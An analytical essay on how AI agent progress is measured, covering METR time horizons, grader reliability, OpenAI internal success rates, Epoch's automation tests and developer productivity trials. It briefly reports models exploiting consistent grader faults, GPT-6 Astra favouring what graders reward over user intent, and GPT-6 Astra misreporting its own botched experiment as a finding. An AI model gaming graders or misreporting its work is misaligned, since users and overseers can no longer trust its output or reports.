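The ratio of the automatic grader's horizon to the maintainers' rises from 2 to 20 and then falls to 6, so the graders don't differ by a roughly constant factor. Over the about 15 months from the first model to the last, the horizon doubled every 4 months under automatic grading and every 7 or 8 months under the maintainers' grading.

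This comparison depends heavily on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model with very short horizons. Without it, the ratio is 5 at the start and 6 at the end. SWE-bench's time estimates are broad ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and cover too few task lengths to estimate a horizon precisely. In METR's fit to all five models, the doubling time was 9.8 months longer with the maintainers' decisions than with automatic grading, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2 months shorter to 158 months longer.

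The trend also differed among the three projects. The gap in adjusted pass rates grew by about 21 points a year on Sphinx and 24 on pytest, but shrank by 12 on scikit-learn, with standard errors of 8 to 11 points. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the results can't show whether the gap has changed since then.

### Tasks that no program can grade

Automatic grading also limits which tasks a benchmark can include. SWE-bench includes only fixes that came with working tests, and METR's 2025 comparison had the same restriction. METR notes that developers write a lot of code without such tests, and that issues with many tests may be more clearly defined than usual. Tasks such as writing good documentation are hard to include because a program can't easily judge the result. Naam argues that mechanical grading biases benchmarks towards tasks with clear-cut answers, even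 within computer science.

METR's time-horizon suite has the same bias. Witkin calls many of its tasks extremely unrealistic but credits Kwa and colleagues with listing five systematic differences from real work. The tasks involve no other agents, and they are scored automatically, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and value judgments. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few carry a heavy penalty for a single mistake. The surroundings also rarely change unless the agent changes them.

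To find out how much such differences matter, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 "messiness factors", features that they expected to make real tasks harder for AI agents than test tasks. For example, a task is messier if mistakes are irreversible, if the situation changes while the agent works, if the agent has to coordinate with others in real time, or if it has to find out for itself what it needs to know. They scored every HCAST and RE-Bench task on a scale from 0 to 16 by counting how many of the factors it had.

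They then compared the models' success rate on each task with the rate predicted from its length, which separates the effect of messiness from the effect of length. Each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not.

Kwa and colleagues split the tasks by length (shorter or longer than an hour) and by messiness to compare trends over time. Models succeeded less often on the messier tasks, but success rates on messier and less messy tasks improved at a similar pace, with no sign of a plateau. Within METR's suite, messiness seems to lower success rates without clearly slowing their improvement.

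### How far the messiness result reaches

The tasks in the suite averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues put writing a good research paper between 9 and 15, so their result provides little evidence about tasks that messy.

One extra point of messiness is associated with a fall in success from 50% to 42%. With a steepness b of 0.6, the value METR used as typical of its suite, the time-horizon formula predicts the same fall when a task becomes about 1.5 times longer. As a rough estimate, if each further point had the same effect, a research paper that scores 12, almost nine points above the average, would be as hard as a task of average messiness some 25 to 30 times as long. At a doubling time of 131 days, models would reach it about 20 months later than a task of the same length and average messiness.

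A delay of that size would not change long-range forecasts much, but the pattern may not continue. One irreversible mistake can ruin an otherwise successful project, so several factors together may do more harm than their separate effects suggest. Some may also affect newer models less.

Every task in the study's suite had an automatic grader, and none involved another agent, so no analysis of these tasks, or of more tasks like them, can show what difference either feature makes.

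The way METR chooses tasks could also affect the slope. According to *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Kwa's reply to METR's critics, METR mostly creates tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. This helps keep the test useful, but if METR predicts well, models will solve the new tasks in that time, while METR leaves out other tasks of the same length that looked hopeless for AI. The post gives an extreme example from outside software, an estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes at making coffee in the real world.

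### Why training favours checkable work

Another reason to expect faster progress on tasks that a program can grade is that developers use them for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and a grader scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model to make it more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. This takes a huge number of attempts, so the grader has to be cheap, fast and accurate.

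Programming and mathematics suit automatic grading because a program can run the tests or compare the answer with a key. Newsroom America cites choosing a new research direction as a contrasting example, where success is ill-defined or slow to appear. If a set of tests runs in one minute and a research result takes three months, the research takes about 130,000 times as long to score.

Inaccurate grading is costly too. Suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict, at random, on a share e of all attempts. The difference in average score between a good approach and a bad one shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, and telling them apart takes roughly

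1 / (1 − 2e)²

times as many attempts.

| Wrong verdicts | Attempts needed, compared with a perfect grader |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 6 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 50% | No number is enough |

Random grading mistakes only slow training, but consistent ones are worse because the model learns to exploit them. If a grader gives long explanations higher scores regardless of quality, training against it will produce long explanations.

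Recent progress fits this account. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, described reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning, as a major advance, particularly where answers are easy to verify. One of their examples is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which the best score rose from about 10% to about 25% in less than a year. But all their examples of this advance are tests with checkable answers, so they show rapid progress on such tests and can't show that models improved more slowly at anything else.

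METR's reviews come closer to a fair comparison, because they judge the same patches on qualities that can be checked automatically and qualities that can't. In 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the main function right in three of the four patches that passed, but wrote too few tests in all four. The 2026 study found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's main improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality, which the automatic grader doesn't measure. So models can improve in ways the grader misses, although a comparison of two models can't establish a rate. METR thought the qualities that can't be checked automatically might be improving at a similar pace to the others, but lagging behind them.

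If language models can replace tests as graders and judge messy work reliably, developers can train on that work in the same way, and METR expects the gap would then be less likely to be a fundamental barrier. One commenter in *METR Research Update* thought developers had already solved this, and pointed to Google DeepMind's polished solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Those are fairly easy to grade, because a proof is either valid or not, however well it is presented.

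In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi writes that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. To him, it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not match the user's intent. This is an impression based on users' reports, not a measurement, and it doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the model. But it is what one would expect from training against a grader with consistent faults.

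### METR's judgment tasks

In their update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR employees considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

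Both tasks resemble parts of a researcher's job that ordinary benchmarks omit. Researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running and recognize weak arguments without an answer key. The results are evidence that progress on programming tasks doesn't fully carry over to the rest of research.

But they are hard to turn into a number. Newsroom America doesn't give the number of designs, the scores, or the share of human designs that METR's staff would have found useful. That share matters a great deal, as did the maintainers' 68%. If staff found only one in ten of their colleagues' designs useful, ten equally good designs from a model would include no useful ones 35% of the time.

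METR's ratings on the design task have improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. A design can apparently clear this bar without being useful to METR's staff, so the bar must be set lower than usefulness or measure something else. A yes-or-no question about usefulness would have shown no progress over a year in which the designs got better.

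Two verbal grades a year apart are not enough to calculate a growth rate or to tell whether the next step up will take three months or three years. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. One reason is that an expert has to read every answer from each new model. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them, but said that a fuller understanding will take much more work.

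### Large projects with a complete specification

Time horizons can understate what agents achieve on real projects that have automatic checks like those in benchmarks. The clearest case is a port, in which programmers rewrite an existing program in another language. The old program defines exactly what the new one must do, and its tests show whether each part does it.

In July 2026, AI agents completed a port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. The port came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days. A programmer who ported 1,000 lines every working day would need more than two years. Lines of code are a poor measure of effort, but even if a programmer needed much less time than that, the project would still far exceed the time horizons of about 12 to 40 hours reported for the leading models of 2026.

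The time-horizon trend gave no reason to expect this. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR writes that growth at the 2019–2025 rate would have put the best 50% horizon at somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Her own software engineering forecasts for the year, made only a month earlier, already felt much too conservative to her.

Tests make such a project possible because they let an agent find its mistakes and try again. Suppose a port has 1,000 separate parts and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If nobody checks the parts, the chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or effectively zero. If reliable tests catch every failure and the agent can make up to four attempts at each part, the chance of failing a part falls to 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The whole port then has a 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of being right, or about 90%.

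The example assumes that the parts don't affect each other and that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one more likely to fail. Real programs often don't meet these assumptions, but the example still shows that good tests can let an unreliable agent succeed by retrying, so that the main limit becomes the cost of the attempts. Agents on SWE-bench can't retry this way because the benchmark hides the tests that decide the result. A port with many testable parts is also closer to many short tasks than to one long task in METR's sense, so completing it doesn't imply a two-year horizon.

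One finished port also can't show how often such projects succeed. Companies are more likely to publicize a success than an abandoned attempt, and Bun belongs to Anthropic, which sells coding agents. SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long projects by Desai and colleagues, also reports failures. Success rates were 30% or lower, even though some projects, such as the C compiler, have detailed specifications. But those agents had only hours for each project, compared with eleven days for the port.

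Passing the old program's tests also doesn't show whether people can understand and maintain the new code, which the maintainers in METR's study were judging. Few projects begin with a working version of the finished product. More often, someone first has to find out what users need and decide how to tell whether the software provides it.

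## Success rates on real work inside companies

AI companies can observe how agents do on work that wasn't chosen for a benchmark, because their own researchers give agents tasks every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, gives the success rate for those tasks. A second report with the same title, published on 18 November, compares March with October.

### How OpenAI counts a success

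The tasks are whatever members of OpenAI's research organization, including those who build infrastructure or manage projects, ask coding agents to do. OpenAI sorts the tasks by an estimate of how long a human would need, but nobody times a human doing them. An AI system, which OpenAI calls an agentic classifier, judges whether the agent succeeded.

In September, OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine. Leaving out the rest can change the success rate a lot. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and the outcome of 30 is uncertain. If 46% of the other 70 succeed, that makes 32 successes, and the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. OpenAI also left out any point on its charts with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI updated its methodology for the November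 comparison, so the new rates don't continue the September charts.

The November rates count only successes without human intervention, which is a demanding standard. In its September report, OpenAI found that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks of the preceding six months. Including those successes more than doubles the success rate for these tasks. An intervention doesn't always mean that the agent was stuck, since researchers also change their minds or add a preference halfway through.

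The unaided rate can also rise because researchers have less time to intervene. A task that would have succeeded anyway counts as unaided only if the researcher leaves the agent alone. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that more than two thirds of researchers now run at least four agents at once at the busiest point of an average day.

### March to October, and one kind of work to another

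| Estimated human time | March | October | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.05 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.28 |

The odds of success roughly tripled in seven months, with a slightly larger gain on the longer tasks. OpenAI also broke down the success rates by kind of work for 1 August to 18 October, using categories that vary in breadth and may overlap. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) give further figures from this breakdown.

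| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

Success rates differ so much between kinds of task that the overall rate depends heavily on which ones researchers delegate. If 43 of every 100 tasks changed from writing serving code to monitoring training runs, the overall rate would rise by 23 points, as much as it rose on 2–4 hour tasks, even if the agents hadn't improved at either. A shift that large within one range of task lengths seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise.

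OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. According to its September data, agents' output grew notably between January and August in technical help and in monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates, which should tend to raise the overall success rate. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which should lower it.

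An agent that fails more than half of its longer tasks can still be very useful if its failures are easy to detect. In two separate hypothetical questions, OpenAI asked 101 staff how much of their team's headcount or computing power they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of headcount and 30% of computing power.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

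In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the 80% time horizons implied by benchmarks with those from OpenAI and Google data. The benchmark horizons, converted from Epoch's ECI scores, are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's for the same models. The horizons in AI 2027, a well-known scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years, are 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's.

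Naam also compares OpenAI's and Google's figures with the converted horizon of the best models available on 1 September 2026, which is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The Google estimate comes only from Naam's ratio, so it deserves less weight than OpenAI's published success rates.

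Google's overall assessment is in line with a short horizon. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its newest frontier model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Argon an ECI score of 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and just behind the leaders, so a weak model does not explain the lack of acceleration.

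The ratio of 133 is hard to reconcile with METR's own results. It implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is two thirds of GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success. But METR's 80% horizons are roughly a quarter to a tenth of its 50% horizons. That would put Astra's 80% horizon at 4 to 10 hours, or 20 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam's ratio of 33 for matched models is within that range. The gap in level is therefore large, but probably smaller than his highest figures.

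Ho (2025) foresaw such a gap in May 2025, when the best models had horizons of about an hour. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gave three reasons why so few ten-minute tasks had been automated. First, horizons differ enormously between fields, and a similar analysis of chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Second, many jobs need a success rate of 95% or more. Third, most work depends on context that the AI system lacks. An AI can write a plausible email in seconds, but a reply to a colleague may depend on a conversation last week and on what the sender wants from the relationship.

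In the discussion under Ho's article, one commenter expected AI to improve more slowly on tests that track economic value more closely. Thomas Kwa of METR predicted instead that such tasks would be harder by a constant factor but that AI would improve on them at similar rates. Naam sides with slower improvement, arguing that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict, so the gap widens every month.

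### Growth at 50%, stagnation at 80%

OpenAI's four success rates allow a rough test of that argument. The horizons below are calculated from those rates, and neither OpenAI nor Naam reported them.

On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the 2–4 hour range is √(2 × 4), or 2.8 hours, and the midpoint of the 4–8 hour range is one doubling higher, at 5.7 hours. In March, the log-odds of success were −1.21 at 2.8 hours and −1.90 at 5.7 hours, so METR's steepness b was 0.69. The log-odds reach zero 1.21/0.69, or 1.74, doublings below 2.8 hours, so the 50% horizon was about 0.85 hours. The same calculation for October gives a b of 0.46 and a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours.

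| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 94 minutes | 339 minutes | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 90% | 5.6 minutes | 4.8 minutes | None (it shrinks) |

The same four numbers show rapid growth at the 50% threshold and almost none at 80%, because the October curve is flatter than the March curve. An analyst can therefore report either result, depending on which threshold they choose.

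The 80% horizon is also the less reliable of the two. The calculation included no tasks shorter than two hours, so a horizon of 16 minutes is almost three doublings below the shortest task. The March and October curves cross at about 8 minutes, and below that length the calculation implausibly implies that agents got worse between the two months.

Rounding in the published success rates alone makes the 80% horizon very uncertain. A published 46% could be anything from 45.5% to 46.5%. Allowing for this in every rate, the 80% horizon was between 9 and 17 minutes in March and between 13 and 20 minutes in October, so it may have fallen slightly or more than doubled. The doubling time of the 50% horizon stays between about 4 and 6 months.

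The fall in b from 0.69 to 0.46 could also be due to chance. Even if each rate came from 1,000 tasks, the fall would be only about 1.5 standard errors, which is weak evidence that the curve flattened. With b held at 0.58 in both months, METR's formula reproduces all four rates to within 1.5 percentage points.

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon with a constant b | 37 minutes | 150 minutes | 3.5 months |
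| 80% horizon with a constant b | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

In this version, horizons on OpenAI's internal tasks doubled as fast at every threshold as those on METR's benchmark, where the reported doubling time is 3.6 months. That would be consistent with Kwa's constant factor. The version with two different slopes supports Naam. It fits the four rates exactly, but any model with as many adjustable numbers as data points would. The four rates are not enough to choose between the versions, but success rates on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would be, because the 80% horizon falls in that range.

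Both versions assume that the human times and the classifier's verdicts are correct and that the mix of tasks stayed stable. Real progress was slower than either version implies if researchers delegated easier work in October than in March, and faster if they delegated harder work.

### Three objections to the ratios

In an addendum, Naam discusses three objections from his critics. One is that the ECI may be the wrong index for research tasks, which consist largely of programming. This objection is correct, but it explains little of the gap. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scores 166 on the whole index, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. The software score is two points below the overall score, which is less than two months of progress at 15 points a year. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, using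 the software score would shorten the converted horizon by about a quarter and reduce a ratio of 33 to about 24.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. A ratio of 33 is five doublings, so Anthropic would need a lead of about a year and a half to account for the gap. Its public models don't have that lead. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the ECI, according to Mantell and Stewart. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, but even a full year at 1.9 times its rivals' pace would gain it only 11 months on them.

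Anthropic instead published the share of its AI research and development that Claude led, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. According to The Rundown AI, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. An agent that needed two corrections could therefore count as leading a task under Anthropic's measure but fail it under OpenAI's. Anthropic also weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Naam criticizes Anthropic for not releasing data as detailed as OpenAI's, which outsiders would need to calculate a comparable horizon.

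The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR removes faulty tasks from its suite, but a researcher's requests can be vague, rest on a mistaken idea or require a password that the agent doesn't have. Neither an agent nor a new employee could finish those without asking someone. If such requests are more than 20% of the total, even a perfect agent would have an 80% horizon of zero.

To see how much this matters, we can assume a fixed share of OpenAI's tasks was impossible in both months. If we divide each success rate by the share of tasks that were possible, then repeat the first calculation with a separate b for each month, we get these horizons for the possible tasks.

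| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 78 minutes | 4 months |

The apparent stagnation disappears if a fifth of the requests were impossible to complete without help. Impossible tasks flatten the curve more as agents improve because they make up more of the remaining failures, much as overly strict tests do on a benchmark. The gap with METR's results also shrinks but doesn't close. Even if 30% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would be 78 minutes, well below the 4 to 10 hours estimated from METR's results.

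Part of the remaining gap may come from whose working time is counted. METR times people who are new to a project, and in one of its tests they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon at 50% success is 40 hours, which is 16 to 18 times the 2.2 to 2.5 hours calculated from OpenAI's data. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows the code, the difference in speed between such researchers and newcomers could explain most of that gap. If they are for any skilled person, it explains much less. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take.

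### Epoch's own jobs

Epoch AI judged agents by the standards it uses for its employees. In February, Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to hand over his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. He still forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Epoch then widened the test to six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The agents had to gather context and use tools as an employee would.

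For each task, Epoch's staff wrote a rubric of criteria for acceptable work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. But Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it.

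Agents generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's style.

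A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. The criteria it meets may be the easy ones. Someone also has to find and fix each mistake, so work that meets most of the criteria can save little time.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

An agent that improved steadily from 65% to 80% would still almost always fail by the employee standard, but improving from 80% to 95% would take it from rarely succeeding to succeeding more often than not. The number of acceptable results can therefore stay near zero during real progress and then rise quickly, so it is a poor measure of the rate of improvement while nearly every attempt fails.

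Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. The two named in the title have the highest ECI scores, but even they could not replace the employees who maintain that index. By the logic of the table, though, a second round of failures a month after the first doesn't show that the models failed to improve.

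Epoch also removes tasks from the test once AI can do them. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Hong and colleagues removed that task, and Epoch now partly automates the step in its daily work. If every task counts equally, keeping a chart task with a perfect score would have raised the leaders' average by about three points. Removing solved tasks affects the test's verdict more, because as long as any tasks remain, the verdict will be that no model can do the work.

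Experts have judged agents' research just as negatively, though in very few cases. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues describe two case studies in which agents produced research results, and the original authors rejected both. Even if authors accepted half of such results, they would reject two in a row a quarter of the time, so the study is better evidence of what kind of work agents fail at than of how often they fail.

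### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which CAIS developed with Scale Labs, covers a wider range of paid work. It consists of 240 real projects from 358 freelancers, worth $600 each on average, in fields including architecture, product design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

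When the index appeared, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Evaluators could judge only 218 of Fable 5's projects before the US government restricted access to the model. Even if it had failed all the others, its rate would be 14.6%. These scores don't include GPT-6 Astra or other models from autumn 2026.

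The automation rate is very low for models that score above 90% on some benchmarks, but it rose 6.4-fold in eight months, doubling about every three months. In log-odds, it gained 2.0, not far below the 2.6 gained on SWE-bench Pro over the same length of time and more than the gain on OpenAI's research tasks. Success rates on real work can evidently be far below benchmark scores and still improve quickly.

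The doubling time is rough because the starting success rate of 2.5% represents only six of 240 projects. With nine successes instead of six, it would have been nearly four months. The success rate also can't keep doubling for long, because three more doublings would take it past 100%. Newer models don't always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, below much older systems.

Some of the early failures may have been easy to fix. According to a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article, 45.6% of failed freelance projects fell short of professional quality, and another 35.7% were incomplete or had malformed files. An agent can quickly raise its success rate by learning to deliver every requested file in the right format, even if its design work doesn't improve. CAIS also runs the models in developers' everyday tools, such as Claude Code, and has added the ability to operate graphical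 programs, so part of a rise may come from a better harness, as with coding benchmarks.

The evaluators' work is expensive, so CAIS tested whether AI judges could replace them. The AI judges ranked the models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times its real score and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times its real score. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but the 3D model was flawed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it to notice this, and operating such software is one of the things AI agents do worst.

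OpenAI's internal success rates also depend on an AI judge. Much of the work is code, which is easier to check than a 3D model, and leaving out uncertain outcomes should remove some of the doubtful cases. But TechRadar notes that work OpenAI's agents appear to have completed can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If the judge misses some of those mistakes, the true success rates are below 46% and 35%. Missing a constant share of them would mainly inflate the rates themselves, but if newer agents make mistakes that are harder to spot, the improvement since March would be exaggerated too.

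## From faster coding to finished software and research

After an agent finishes a task, someone has to check the result. A colleague then reviews and merges the code, the project releases it, and people may or may not start using it. The time AI saves in writing code can be lost at any of these steps.

### How a capable agent can slow people down

Delegating a task saves time only if the agent succeeds often enough to make up for the time spent on instructions and checking. Suppose a task takes T hours by hand, instructing the agent and checking its work take c hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and the person starts from scratch after a failure. The expected time with the agent is

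c + (1 − p)T

which is less than T only if p is greater than c/T. For a three-hour task with one hour of instructions and checking, the agent has to succeed more than a third of the time. At the success rates that OpenAI reported for agents working alone on tasks of about this length, delegation would have cost 10% more time in March (23% success) and saved 13% in October (46%). An agent can therefore be good enough to complete many tasks and still slow its user down.

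### METR's trial of experienced developers

METR tested AI's effect on real work in the first half of 2025. It recruited 16 developers from major open-source projects, who picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and split large ones into pieces of an hour or two. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. Because the same people worked under both conditions, differences in skill between AI users and non-users could not explain the result.

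The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

METR had recently reported that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours, so METR (2025) worried that readers would conclude from the slowdown that AI tools weren't useful at all. The two findings are compatible because the developers in the slowdown study knew their projects far better than the newcomers METR timed for its time-horizon estimates, and their code had to satisfy more than an automatic grader.

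### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates in February. The last column converts the change in time into speed.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
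| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so the estimates alone don't establish a speed-up. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it bases this partly on conversations with developers and calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the new data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration".

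The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

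Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI shortens seven of them by 5% and the other three by 80%. AI then cuts the total from 20 hours to 14.5, a saving of 27.5%. If the developer leaves those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5%. METR argues that the bias is limited because a minority of developers and tasks are missing, but a minority can account for most of the gain, as the three tasks do here.

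Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If those were the tasks that would have taken longest by hand, the estimates understate the speed-up further. Other problems could bias the estimates in either direction. Developers sometimes wrote more tests or documentation under one condition than the other, and those who worked on something else while an agent was running had trouble estimating how long a task had taken.

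METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. It also expects these selection effects to grow as models improve. If it repeated the trial every year, it would lose more of the tasks with the largest gains each time, and the results would show slower improvement than developers experienced.

### Comparing two models on one task

METR has since piloted a design that avoids most of these problems. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, METR randomly assigned every participant to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further.

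People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. Nobody had to work without AI, and participants couldn't hold back the tasks that would gain the most. Counting only active human time also reduces confusion about hours when an agent works alone.

The 1.8x is the advantage of one model over another, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.84x or 1.22x from the earlier trials, which compared AI with no AI. It also doesn't mean that people with Fable 5 produced a result 1.8 times as good in the same time. If each doubling of working time cut the script's running time by another 10%, working 1.8 times as fast would be worth slightly less than one doubling, and after eight hours the script's running time would be only about 9% lower than with the other model. The pilot covers a single task with an easily measured outcome, the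 kind of work on which AI does best, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its other research.

Surveys can cover much more varied work. In May, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. "Speed" compares how long tasks take with and without AI, while "value" reflects how much the work matters to workers, their teams or their managers. For example, someone might use AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. The speed-up is tenfold, but if the chart is worth only two hours of work, the value per hour has doubled. The 349 respondents reported a median gain in value of 1.4x to 2x, but METR doubted that the true gain was so large.

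The first trial suggests how large the error might be. The developers in it believed they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed but were actually working at 0.84 times, an overestimate by a factor of 1.5. If the survey's respondents overestimated by the same factor, their real gain would be between 0.9x and 1.3x. This comparison is rough, because the developers were judging speed rather than value, and workers may have become better judges since then.

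### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks AI use at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, with data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI tools and did not limit their use.

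| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per engineer, including months with none | 2.31x |
| Pull requests written per active developer | 2.09x |
| Estimated gain for the same developer from using AI | 1.46x |

The first two figures compare April 2026 with early 2025 and include the effects of everything that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using it. They then subtracted the change over the same months among other developers at the company whose use of AI had not changed, a method called difference-in-differences. If a developer's output rises by 30% while the comparison group's rises by 10%, the estimated effect of AI is 20 percentage points.

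He and colleagues treat 1.46x as their main estimate. It could be too low, because some company-wide changes, such as a shift to automated review, were responses to AI. It could also be too high, because the company didn't assign the tools at random, and developers may have started using AI just when they were about to become more productive anyway. Other statistical methods that estimate the gain as a single step give estimates between 14% and 42%.

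Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and doubled only after about nine months. Developers may have needed that time to learn the tools, but the models also improved during it. He and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by looking for jumps in output after three model releases. They found an equally large jump at a made-up release date in August 2025, so the method couldn't separate the effect of a better model from that of the general rise in use. The study therefore can't show how much output rises for each doubling of a benchmark's time horizon.

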